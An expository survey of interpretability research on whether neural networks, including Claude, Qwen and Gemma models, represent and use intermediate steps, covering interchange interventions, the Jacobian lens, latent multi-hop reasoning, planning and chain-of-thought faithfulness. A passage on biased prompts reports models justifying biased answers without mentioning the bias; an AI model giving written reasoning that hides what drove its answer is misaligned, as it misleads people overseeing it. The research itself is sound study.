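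The definition allows several network states to translate into the same value, so the equation can hold even if the site stores the two numbers being added instead of their sum. For example, if the site holds the first two digits of the row number, π_S can translate both 61 and 34 as 7. The addition then happens in the translation. A researcher who wants to say that the network represents the sum also needs evidence that the site no longer carries the two digits.

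### Interchange accuracy

Real networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers measure how often the two agree. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) used the term interchange intervention accuracy for the percentage of swaps that give the same output in the network and the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues define it as

IIA = E_{i∼P} [ 1{ out(τ(L_i)) = out(H_{ω(i)}) } ],

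where P is the probability distribution from which the researcher draws interventions, "out" selects the output, and the expression in braces counts 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they do not. When the base and source inputs are always identical, the swaps change nothing and this is just the network's ordinary accuracy.

The adding machines have 1,000 possible settings, so there are a million ordered pairs of base and source inputs. The stepwise machine would score 100% on them. A network can get every question right and still score below 100%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* describes one that correctly judged whether two statements were both true, for all four combinations of true and false. There were two variables to swap and 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each, which made 32 possible swaps. Six gave the wrong output, so the network's interchange accuracy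 was 26/32, or 81.25%.

A score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because guessing will match the algorithm about half the time if the only answers are true and false. The algorithm also predicts that some swaps will leave the answer unchanged, so a network that ignored those swaps would still get credit for them. In their 2021 work on BERT, Geiger and colleagues paid special attention to what they called impactful pairs, those for which the algorithm predicted a change.

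The score also depends on how much of the computation the algorithm specifies. Suppose the proposed step is the total, a + b + c, and the answer is a copy of it. Any network that adds correctly must carry either the total or the numbers needed to compute it, so a large enough site will always pass. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call this algorithm the trivial model because it is perfectly accurate but leaves the network a black box.

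One experiment amounts to testing the adding machine on a real language model. Researchers trained GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, until it could perfectly add three numbers from 1 to 10. They then searched each layer for the three inputs, the three possible partial sums and the total. Up to layer 4, they could swap each input separately. By layer 11, only the total was left.

In between, the model changed gradually. The sum of the first two numbers, x + y, scored higher than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number when it processes the second. But none of the three scored perfectly, and a good score for x + y would not by itself show that the site no longer represented x and y separately.

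Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a score of, say, 70% means that the algorithm is mostly right or that it gives a misleading account of what the network does. They let different algorithms explain different inputs, since a network might, for instance, add step by step for some inputs and not for others. They report both the accuracy and the share of inputs explained by an algorithm other than the trivial one.

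### Finding a step that is spread over many neurons

The register in the adding machine is a single part, but most neurons in a trained network contribute to several things at once. Swapping neurons one by one can then miss a step that is really there. Geiger and colleagues show this with a network that judges whether two statements, x and y, are both true, where 1 means true and 0 means false. With rounded weights, its two neurons are

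n₁ = 0.94x − 0.34y and n₂ = 0.34x + 0.94y,

and it answers "true" if n₁ + n₂ is more than 1.8. This happens only when x and y are both 1.

Suppose that x = 0 and y = 1 in the base input, and that both are 1 in the source input. Moving x from the source to the base should make the answer "true". But if a researcher copies n₁, the neurons hold 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the answer is still "false". This happens because n₁ contains a mixture of x and y. The combination 0.94n₁ + 0.34n₂, however, equals x. Swapping that combination and leaving the rest unchanged produces the predicted "true".

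Distributed alignment search finds such combinations automatically. Each combination is a direction in the space of possible activations, much as northeast is a direction on a map without being one of its axes. The method starts with arbitrary directions and makes swaps along them. It then adjusts the directions by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to reduce an error, until the network's answers after the swaps match the algorithm's predictions. The network's weights stay fixed.

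If h_b and h_s are the lists of activations at the site in the base and source runs, the state after the swap is

h′ = h_b + Rᵀ(R h_s − R h_b).

The matrix R has one row for each direction the researcher wants to swap, and the rows are at right angles to one another. Multiplying a state by R measures how far it extends along each of these directions. The expression in brackets is therefore the difference between the two runs in those directions alone, and Rᵀ converts it back into activations. Everything in h_b at right angles to the chosen directions stays the same. The researcher has to choose how many directions to use, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to learn this number too.

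In the network that compared pairs of objects, the best swaps of whole neurons agreed with the algorithm 73% of the time when the algorithm had a step for each pair. Distributed alignment search reached 100% in some settings. Without it, the researchers might have concluded that the network took no such steps.

A search this flexible can also find a direction that produces the expected result in a network that did not use that direction. Geiger and colleagues tried the method on networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the task. The method failed in small networks, but its scores rose when the layer had far more neurons than the 16 numbers in the input. Two useful checks are therefore to run the same search on an untrained network and to test the directions on pairs of inputs that the search did not use.

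### The controls a sound test needs

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane gave the language model Qwen3-4B a list of facts about things with invented names and asked it questions that required following a chain of those facts. The model wrote out each step. The researchers then replaced the activations at one written step with those from a run in which that step had a different result. At their main layer, the model's answer changed to the one implied by the different result in 76.9% of cases. The experiment also includes four controls that would suit most interchange interventions.

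- **Random position.** They put the same activations somewhere other than the step. The answer flipped to the target in 11.3% of cases, so most of the effect depended on where the activations went.
- **Unrelated source.** They inserted a name from another problem, about which the current prompt contained no facts. A model that simply repeated whatever they inserted would have answered with that name. It did so in only 1% to 15% of cases.
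- **Swap after the answer.** Once the model has given its answer, nothing can change it. The researchers found no flips, as expected. Any flips would have pointed to a mistake in the code or the scoring.
- **Ceiling.** They made the swap at the original fact in the prompt and let the model write out its reasoning again. The answer flipped to the target in 83% of cases. Even changing the information at its origin did not always work, so 83% is a fairer standard for the swapped step than 100%.

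An intervention can come too late even before the model answers. Overwriting the stepwise machine's register has no effect after the machine has added c. In Qwen3-4B, the effect of swapping a written step disappeared by layer 20 of 36, probably because the model had already used the information. Testing only the later layers would have wrongly suggested that the answer did not depend on the steps.

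Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a stricter comparison for experiments that search for a direction. The researcher repeats the whole search with scrambled labels, so that the resulting direction cannot stand for the step, and then makes the same intervention with it. The evidence for the step is only the difference between the two effects:

specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I_0).

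Here Δ(I_C) is the effect of the real intervention and Δ(I_0) is the effect of the control. In one of Eftekharizadeh's experiments, the tested direction had a clearly larger effect than a random one. But a direction derived from scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the tested direction's effect, so a random direction would have been too weak a control.

Eftekharizadeh also recommends measuring how much each intervention changes the activations, since a larger change may have a larger effect regardless of what it represents. Researchers should choose the site before they see the intervention's results, and use the final test data only once. Otherwise they could keep trying sites until one seemed to work. If the test fails, they can conclude only that the network's use of the step is "not established", because the network might represent the step elsewhere or in another form.

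*Position* (2026) adds that papers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. Joshi and colleagues would limit the claims themselves. A successful intervention shows that changing the chosen site changes the answer under the conditions tested, but not that the researcher has found the only mechanism or that the mechanism works the same way on other inputs.

### How this compares with Dennett's test

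An interchange intervention follows the logic of Dennett's test. The effect, E, is that the answer changes to the one that follows from the new step. This should happen if the network represents the step and bases its answer on it, but not if it represents only the conclusion. Elman and McClelland's prediction about "capes" was specific in the same way.

The controls also give rough values for the ratio that was hard to estimate for brains, where psychologists studying the blind spot had no comparable controls. In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's experiment, the ceiling suggests that swapping a step the model used would produce a flip to the target about 83% of the time. The random position suggests a rate of about 11% for a swap that missed the step. One flip therefore favours the step by about 7 to 1 (0.83 to 0.11), and one failure counts against it by about 5 to 1 (0.89 to 0.17). These figures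 assume that the two controls fairly represent swaps that hit and miss a step the model used.

The main difference is that Dennett looked for effects that occur naturally. When people adapt to an illusory line, their brains produce both the line and the tilt aftereffect, and the experimenter only has to measure the aftereffect. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter causes the effect by putting the network into a state it did not reach by itself. The swap is harmless in the adding machine, since somebody could have set the dials to 6, 1 and 4. In a large network, it may create a mixture of two runs that no input would produce, and the network's reaction to that mixture may differ from its normal behaviour.

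An interchange intervention tests whether the conclusion depends on the step, which natural effects often leave unclear. The third adding machine, which stores the 7 only after finding the 12, passes Dennett's test because its lamp lights up for 7, but it fails an interchange intervention because swapping the stored 7 doesn't change its display. The swap would succeed if the experimenter watched the lamp instead of the display.

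## Do networks represent steps that they never write down?

A language model that completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with its next token cannot write "spider" first. If it works out that the animal is a spider as an intermediate step, it has to do so in a single pass through its layers.

### Early work on two-step questions

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang and colleagues found substantial evidence that two-step questions activate the middle fact inside a model, but only moderate evidence that the model then uses it to reach the answer.

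In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran and colleagues suggested why models get some two-step questions wrong. Models tended to work out the middle fact in early layers but began the second step much later. Each layer runs only once per pass, so a model could reach the second step after it had passed the layers that held the fact it needed. When the researchers copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one, models corrected some of their wrong answers.

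In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues changed the intermediate fact, Texas, that the model used to link Dallas to its state capital, Austin. When they replaced the model's internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, it answered Sacramento instead. But their method was too slow to show how often models reach answers through an intermediate fact.

### The words a model is ready to say

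*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) introduced a faster method called the Jacobian lens. For any layer and token position, it lists the words that the activations there make the model more likely to output, next or later in the text.

To build the lens, the researchers ran a model on 1,000 ordinary prompts and calculated how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would change those in the last layer. They averaged the results into a single matrix for each layer ℓ:

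J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ].

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and position t, h_final,t′ is the list in the last layer at the same or a later position, and E is the average over prompts and positions. Mathematicians call a table of derivatives like this a Jacobian. The readout for a list of activations h is

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

The product J_ℓ h estimates what h would contribute to the last layer. The model's own final step then rescales this estimate (norm), gives every token a score (W_U), and turns the scores into probabilities (softmax).

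Averaging over many prompts matters because, on a single prompt, a change in the activations can affect the output for reasons specific to that text. Averaging leaves the words that the activations tend to promote in any context. An older tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final step directly to a middle layer, which assumes that all layers represent information in the same way. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output from a middle layer, so it tends to skip the intermediate fact and show the answer.

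*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares the Jacobian and logit lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. For a prompt about "the animal that spins webs", the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. However, both lenses are forms of decoding, and neither shows that Gemma used the word in later computation.

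### Turning the spider into an ant

The lens also gives each token a direction at each layer, and Gurnee and colleagues used these directions to intervene. They measured how far the activations extended along the directions for "spider" and "ant", and then exchanged the two amounts. If V contains the two directions and c = V†h is the pair of amounts, the new activations are

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

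where σ swaps the two numbers in c. The pseudoinverse V† is needed because the directions may not be at right angles. If the activations contained 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", they would contain 1 and 5 after the swap. Everything outside those two directions stays the same. An ordinary interchange intervention would need a second run, on a question about ants, to supply the replacement.

This is the swap that changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. The researchers tested how often it works on 50 two-step questions with known middle facts, replacing each fact with a random alternative of the same kind. The model's top answer changed to the one implied by the new fact in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

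Swapping the middle fact, the animal, took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model used the fact before it had computed the answer. The direction for "spider" might instead contain a little of the direction for "8", so that swapping the animals worked only because it also swapped the answers. In that case, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

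The researchers also checked whether the lens had found the part of the representation that affects the answer. For 90 two-step questions, they built a representation of the middle fact without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same fact in different ways. They split it into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically explained only 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer to the target in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for swapping the much larger remainder. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when they held the lens directions for the middle fact fixed, so most of its effect had passed through those directions.

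This is a warning about decoding. A probe trained to find "spider" could rely mostly on activations that have little effect on the answer.

A failed swap is harder to interpret. The model may not have used the middle fact, or the swap may have missed part of it, since the basic lens has directions only for single tokens. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, adapted the lens to models that process both images and text. Their interventions could redirect answers to multi-step questions, and the effects generally grew when they used directions for several words per concept instead of one.

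A separate experiment shows how much the results depend on the concept. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes swapping "France" for "China" in four questions. The answers changed to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language, Asia for the continent and the yuan for the currency. In the full set of 192 swaps, which also covered months, animals and number words, only 76 produced the expected answer, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

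Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They tended to fail when the original concept had been only weakly present in the lens. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them in directions that the lens doesn't match.

### Could the model be adding "French" to "capital"?

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains comments that Anthropic invited from outside experts. In it, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, considers one way a swap could succeed even if the model had not taken two steps.

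His example was "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". Suppose a model represents Paris roughly as the sum of a "French" direction and a "capital city" direction. The word "champagne" could supply the French direction while "capital" simultaneously supplies the other, producing Paris without the model having to identify the country and then look up its capital. Yet replacing the French direction with a Chinese one would still change the answer to Beijing.

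If the model worked like this, swapping Paris for Beijing should be about as effective as swapping France for China in the same layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, swapping the middle fact was much more effective in the layers where the model seemed to be between the two steps, which Nanda found convincing.

He and two colleagues then repeated the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, a weaker open model, and got a different result. Swapping the middle fact had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and involved simply related pairs like France and Paris. Whatever the reason, the Qwen experiment provides little evidence of a separate step, and the researchers could not have learned this just from seeing that the middle-fact swaps had some effect.

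Arithmetic is harder to explain as a sum of associations. When Claude Opus 4.5 completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" in one pass, 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking about 71% of the way through the layers. The next result, 42, reached the top about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this order with patching experiments, and Nanda noted that the same layers stood out when they estimated the directions for the numbers without the lens. His group failed to reproduce the arithmetic result in Qwen, but he thought the cause could be the weaker model or a mistake by the group.

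### What the model does without these representations

The same piece of information can affect one result and not another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in languages such as Spanish, without naming the language, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens directions. The model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

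The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks. Someone who only decoded the word might have concluded that both results depended on it. The model must have used some other representation of the language to continue the text.

In another task, the lens didn't show information that the model clearly had. Claude can continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters each line contains. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the line's length, numbers appeared, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S, so the answer depended on a number that the model never wrote down.

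The researchers also tried ablation, removing the ten most active lens directions at each position over a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Claude did about as well as before at judging the sentiment of a text, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage, but much worse at decoding ciphers, completing analogies, translating and writing sonnets.

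Translation and sonnets involve more than chains of facts, so the ablation must have removed something besides intermediate steps. The results on school mathematics problems bear more directly on steps, because the ablation did far more damage when Claude had to answer at once than when it could write out its reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues think written steps replace some of the steps the model would otherwise have to hold in its activations.

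They also compare the lens directions to a global workspace. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop a version of the theory, called the finding a landmark. They noted that the representations have what Dennett called "fame in the brain", meaning that many processes can use them.

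Dehaene and colleagues also had reservations. In the brain, a stimulus seems to enter the workspace abruptly and completely or not at all, and they thought the experiments had not fully shown this for Claude. About 25 lens directions were active at a time, while most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. The brain's workspace probably relies on specialised cells and circulating signals, while the lens directions share their units with everything else and information passes through the layers only once per token. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of events.

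Further tests by Anthropic weakened some of these points. When the researchers gave the model a blend of two country names, the early layers reflected the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the layers, the activations reflected only one country or the other. The 25 directions also seemed to form only about six distinct ideas. The remaining reservations concern the comparison with consciousness. They don't cast doubt on the spider example, because a model can base one result on another without a body or circulating signals.

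### Getting the answer without the step

A correct answer to a two-step question may come from a shortcut, such as a direct link from the first entity to the answer or a guess from part of the question. Yao and colleagues reported in 2024 that models could still answer some two-step questions after researchers removed the models' knowledge of the first fact.

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, tried to rule out shortcuts before looking inside the models. One question asks for the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country. The intermediate step is Australia, and the answer is Canberra. They wrote two shortened versions of each question, one without the first entity and one without the first relation. Removing the relation here would leave something like "the capital of Rod Laver". A model that can answer either shortened version is probably guessing from an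 association. They kept a question only if the model knew both separate facts and failed both shortened versions in all five languages they studied.

Llama 3.1 70B answered 3,538 of the remaining 10,059 English questions correctly, or 35%. Qwen 2.5 72B answered about 41% of a different selection of questions correctly. The controls make it more likely that the correct answers depended on both parts of the question, but they can't rule out a memorised link from the whole question to the answer, as in the table machine, because removing any part of the question would break that link too.

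Liu and colleagues tested longer chains on two older, smaller models, without such controls. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly, counting only those for which it got every separate fact right.

| Model | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 44% | 27% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 41% | 41% |

Stronger models can certainly do more than GPT-J, but it is hard to give a limit. In mid-2026, Nanda gave arithmetic with two or three steps as an example of what leading models can do in one pass. Claude Opus 4.5's calculation of 49 takes three operations. A model may be able to guess the end of a long chain of well-known facts, so success on such a chain doesn't show how many steps the model went through.

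The order in which facts appear across layers suggests that some of this guessing happens. Liu and colleagues used a decoding method called Patchscopes, which inserts an activation from one prompt into a second prompt designed to elicit a description. If the model then writes about Australia, the activation presumably carried information about Australia.

On two-step questions, the results fit the idea that the model works through the steps in order. In Llama 3 8B, the middle fact could first be decoded at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at layer 10.1. On questions with four facts, the order was reversed, with the answer appearing at layer 4.2 and the first middle fact at layer 5.6. The researchers call this layer-order inversion, and it became more common as the chains of facts got longer.

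If an answer appears in a model before the first middle fact does, the model cannot have used that fact to produce the early answer. The third adding machine behaves like this when it displays 12 before it stores 7. But the early answer may be only a first guess. For example, a question that ends by asking for a language has a few likely answers whatever comes before. The model could start with a guess, work through the facts, and give that answer because the facts lead to it too.

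The researchers scrambled activations in the early layers to see whether the early guess matters. In GPT-J, scrambling those at the end of the question, where the answer had appeared early, did more damage than scrambling those at the first entity. In Llama 3, the activations at the first entity mattered much more. This fits their view that weaker models rely more on something like intuition. The evidence is indirect, though, because the last words also carry information about what the question asks, and scrambling would destroy that too.

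Liu and colleagues conclude that models recall many related facts at once, with varying strength, and that later layers select among them. On this view, an orderly sequence of steps is only the most likely route to the answer. That is compatible with the results from Claude, where swapping the middle fact worked for most two-step questions but not all. No one has yet run the same swaps on a large set of four-fact questions. Doing so would show whether the answer still depends on the middle facts when it can be decoded before they can.

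### Having the step but failing to use it

Models also fail some questions even when they can recall both of the facts needed to answer them. They may fail even after retrieving the middle fact.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer network from scratch on invented facts, so they knew exactly what it had seen. Each of the 40,000 single facts linked one of 2,000 entities to another by a relation. The network learned all the single facts. It also saw many two-step questions during training, but 5% of the facts never appeared in any of them.

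After long training, the network answered new two-step questions perfectly when both facts came from the 95%. It also made clear progress when only the first fact came from the 5%, but its accuracy stayed close to chance when the second fact came from the 5%.

The middle entity appeared in the activations by layer 5. To test whether its representation was general, the researchers replaced it with one taken from a different fact that led to the same entity. This swap doesn't change the correct answer, so a network that represents the entity consistently should still give that answer. The network usually failed early in training, but its success rate later rose along with its accuracy on new questions. Replacing the activations with noise lowered performance, so the network had not simply ignored them.

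The failure occurred in the upper layers. When the network learns a single fact, the lower layers retrieve the answer and the upper layers only translate it into an output. This doesn't train the upper layers to look up a fact about an entity that the lower layers have just produced. They learn to do that only for facts that appear as the second step in training. For other facts, the network represents the result of the first step but cannot complete the second.

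Two remedies support this explanation. The researchers trained the upper layers on the neglected facts, presented as activations, without showing the network any new two-step questions, and accuracy on the failed questions improved substantially. They also built a network that uses the same layers twice, so that the layers that retrieve the first fact can also retrieve the second. Its accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact came from the 5%, and to 84% when both did. Biran and colleagues had described the same problem in 2024, and in these experiments the researchers could control its cause.

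Experiments by Kim and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in large models. They looked for attention heads (the components that move information between token positions) that help carry the middle fact to the answer. They chose heads that mattered when the model had to work out the middle fact, but not when the question supplied it. Disabling these heads made the correct answer much less likely, with an effect 39 to 89 times that of disabling random heads.

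The researchers also amplified the output of these heads on questions that a model had answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. This corrected up to 51.7% of the errors without any training. In those cases the model contained the knowledge it needed, but the heads' output was too weak. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a model did not represent the step.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

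Some developers train models to take extra steps without writing them down. Before answering, such a model produces a series of vectors, or lists of numbers, and takes each one back in as input. The vectors replace a written chain of thought, but people can't read them directly.

The small network in Liang and Pan's study learned to do this from a teacher, a version of the same model that wrote out its calculations. The network had to reproduce the teacher's internal state just before the answer, using six vectors instead of text. Its task was to compute s = x₁x₂ + 1 and then sx₃ + 1, with numbers that wrap around at 50. Only its earliest vectors affected the answer.

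The network handled the two stages of the calculation differently. It used the vectors for s, but passed x₃ almost directly to the position where it combined the two and gave the answer. When the researchers stopped that position from reading any of the vectors or the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%.

Liang and Pan also swapped states between problems with the same x₃ but different values of s. Swapping the state at the start of the vectors or at the first two vectors changed the answer, but the effect soon disappeared at later vectors. This result alone doesn't show whether the state carried the intermediate step or the conclusion. Suppose x₃ is 2 in both problems, while s is 13 in one and 31 in the other. The answers are 27 and 13, since 63 wraps around to 13. If moving the state for 31 into the first problem changes the answer to 13, the state could have carried either the step,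 31, or the conclusion, 13.

Another of their experiments rules out the possibility that the vectors carried the final answer. They gave the network a wrong x₃ and restored all the vectors from a correct run. If the vectors had carried the final answer, this should have corrected the network's wrong answers, but it corrected none of them. The vectors must therefore have carried s, or at least the numbers that determine it.

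With three operations, the network represented both intermediate results. With four to 31 operations, researchers could reliably decode only the last one or two. The task itself, rather than a shortcut by the network, explains much of this. Multiplying by 10 and wrapping around at 50 can give only 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, so 50 possible earlier results are reduced to five. After such a step, much of what came before makes no difference to the answer.

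Of the 49 possible multipliers, only 20 share no factor with 50 and keep all the earlier results distinct. The chance that the last k multipliers all do so is

(20/49)^k,

which is less than 7% for k = 3. A network can therefore do well by keeping a rough summary of the early steps and calculating only the last few.

If the numbers wrap around at a prime such as 41, multiplication never turns two different results into the same one, so every earlier step affects the answer. The network should then need every step, but it did not learn to produce them. Its accuracy dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate result could no longer be decoded. Liang and Pan found the same pattern in a task that used arbitrary tables instead of arithmetic. These networks had only a few layers, so a larger one might manage longer chains. But the results show that a network with extra room for steps will not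 necessarily use it for them.

### Steps that lie in the future

A plan is a different sort of intermediate step. A chess player may first work out a good move for later, then choose a current move that leads to it. The later move is an intermediate step in choosing the current one, even though it is played second.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues looked for such steps in the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. The network can suggest a move in a single pass, without searching through possible games, and it keeps a separate list of activations for each square of the board. The researchers took positions with one clearly best line of play and, one square at a time, replaced the activations with those from a slightly altered position in which a different move was best.

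Replacing the activations at the destination square of the player's following move made the network much less likely to choose the right move now. Replacing them at most other squares had far less effect. A probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The experiment measured how much support the right move lost, so it was closer to an ablation than to a test for a flip to target. The intervention shows that the choice depended on information at the square of a future move, and the probe result makes it likely that this information was about that move.

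Bush and colleagues went further in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can get stuck by pushing one the wrong way. They trained probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would later step onto it and the direction in which the player would later push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed a map of the planned route. When the researchers added the probes' vectors for a different route to the activations, the network generally followed the new route, even if it was longer. This is a flip to target because they had chosen the new route in advance.

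Language models can plan too. In their 2025 study, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a poem whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, the model represented "rabbit" as a possible last word, and it ended the line with that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green".

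Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to find a planned rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night," Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" when the model was at the start of the second line. Swapping it for "light" changed the ending to "morning light".

The change from "coming" to "morning" is the more telling part of this result, because a swap that only made the model more likely to output "light" would give no reason for the word before it to change. The model seems to have produced "morning" because it suited the planned rhyme, so the rhyme was a step towards a word that came before it in the text. Nanda's group could not reproduce the rhyming result in Qwen and, as with arithmetic, could not tell whether the model was too weak or their experiment was at fault.

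## Does the answer depend on the steps that a model writes down?

A language model that writes "3 + 4 = 7, 7 + 5 = 12" may have reached 12 without using the written 7. It may have represented 12 in its activations before it wrote the 7, or computed 12 separately from the text. In either case, replacing the written 7 with another number would leave the answer unchanged, as it would for the 7 that the third adding machine stores after it displays 12.

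Models can learn to skip some of the steps they write. In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, to solve problems in fewer written steps. For sums of numbers with up to three digits, its average solution shrank from 2.86 steps to 1.46, while its accuracy stayed above 99%. The model may still have needed every written step before this training, since it could have learned during training to do internally what it used to do in writing.

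Stopping a model early gives better evidence that some of its text is idle. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, while the models were still writing their reasoning. On questions that mostly required recalling a fact, the probes could predict the answer long before the text revealed it. Ending the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident cut up to 80% of the tokens on these questions and up to 30% on a set of hard science questions, with similar accuracy. The early stops show that the models could answer about as well without the rest of the text, whereas the probes alone would show only that the answer was present.

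### Early tests with biased prompts and damaged text

In one of the first tests, published in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues biased models towards a particular answer, for example by arranging the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always (A). The models justified the biased answers without mentioning the bias, as Jia and Mu recount in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). The written reasoning therefore left out something that influenced the answer. But the answer could still have depended on that reasoning, because the bias might have led the model to write a bad argument that then led it to the biased answer.

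Tamera Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, changed the written reasoning itself by cutting it off early or inserting a mistake, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably not needed the missing or altered part. A changed answer was harder to interpret, because it could mean that the model had relied on the original step or only that the edit had disrupted its processing.

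### Swapping a written step

Among tests of written reasoning, the experiment by Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, whose controls came up earlier, is the closest to Dennett's. It used chains of invented facts that were two to six steps long, with 50 questions for each length.

Suppose the list gives Dax's teacher as Grunkum, Grunkum's neighbour as Wug, and Blick's neighbour as Toma. Asked for the neighbour of Dax's teacher, the model writes "Grunkum" and then "Wug". The researchers changed Dax's teacher to Blick in the list and recorded the activations where the model wrote "Blick". They then replaced the activations for "Grunkum" in the original run with these and let the model continue. If the model based its answer on the written step, it should answer "Toma".

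Qwen3-4B gave the predicted name after 76.9% of swaps at the written step, compared with 11.3% of swaps at the random position and a ceiling of 83% for swaps at the original fact in the prompt. It gave some other wrong name after at most 19% of swaps at the written step.

The recorded state could have contained "Toma" as well as "Blick", since Toma was the right answer in the run it came from. That seems unlikely at layer 8 of 36. Typing the new name into the text, which supplies only the step, also changed the answer to the predicted one.

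### Why editing the text has a larger effect

When the researchers edited the text instead of the activations, the answer changed to the predicted name in 88.2% of cases. On matched questions, 111 answers changed only after the text edit and 14 only after the activation swap. The difference between the two methods was 20.2 percentage points for two-step questions and 6.6 points for six-step questions.

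Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model depends on its own steps. The edited text conflicts with the facts in the prompt, and the model may continue from whatever is written. The edit would then show how the model treats a step that somebody else supplied, but not whether it had used its own. Their explanation fits the larger difference on short questions, where the model could most easily have found the answer without writing anything.

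Some of the difference, however, probably comes from the swap itself. Replacing the activations at layer 8 leaves the earlier layers unchanged, and they may already have passed "Grunkum" on to later positions. A text edit removes the old name from every layer. The swap also achieved only 83% at the source of the information, so it could hardly have matched the text edit's 88.2% even if the model had used every step. The swap's 76.9% is about 93% of that 83% ceiling (the paper gives 96%, which doesn't follow from its figures). The share of written steps that the model used may well lie between 76.9% and 88.2%.

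The results for a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, depended much more on the number of steps. Swaps changed its answer to the predicted one 68.4% of the time on two-step questions but only 29.7% of the time on six-step questions. The larger model stayed between 75% and 79% throughout. The researchers think that the smaller model's written steps turn into narration as the problem gets longer.

Alternatively, the smaller model may have followed the new step and then made a mistake at a later one. Text editing scored only 9 to 19 points higher than swapping, so it too must have missed the predicted answer on most six-step questions. The researchers could also use only 120 of this model's 250 runs, because the others had a wrong answer or the wrong format.

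The researchers also note that looking up invented facts may differ from mathematics or programming, and that both models are small and belong to one family. Another limit is that swapping a name's activations in the earliest layers is almost the same as changing the name in the text.

### When the model has another route

Jia and Mu found far less dependence on written steps in ordinary problems. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step in its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. Some alterations changed a number or an operator, while others inserted a false statement, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct.

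With the model Gemma-2-9B, the alteration led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 22.3% on general knowledge questions, and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The kind of alteration explained little of the difference between tasks. False statements led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases on GSM8K, while altered numbers did so in 64.5% of cases on the multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard.

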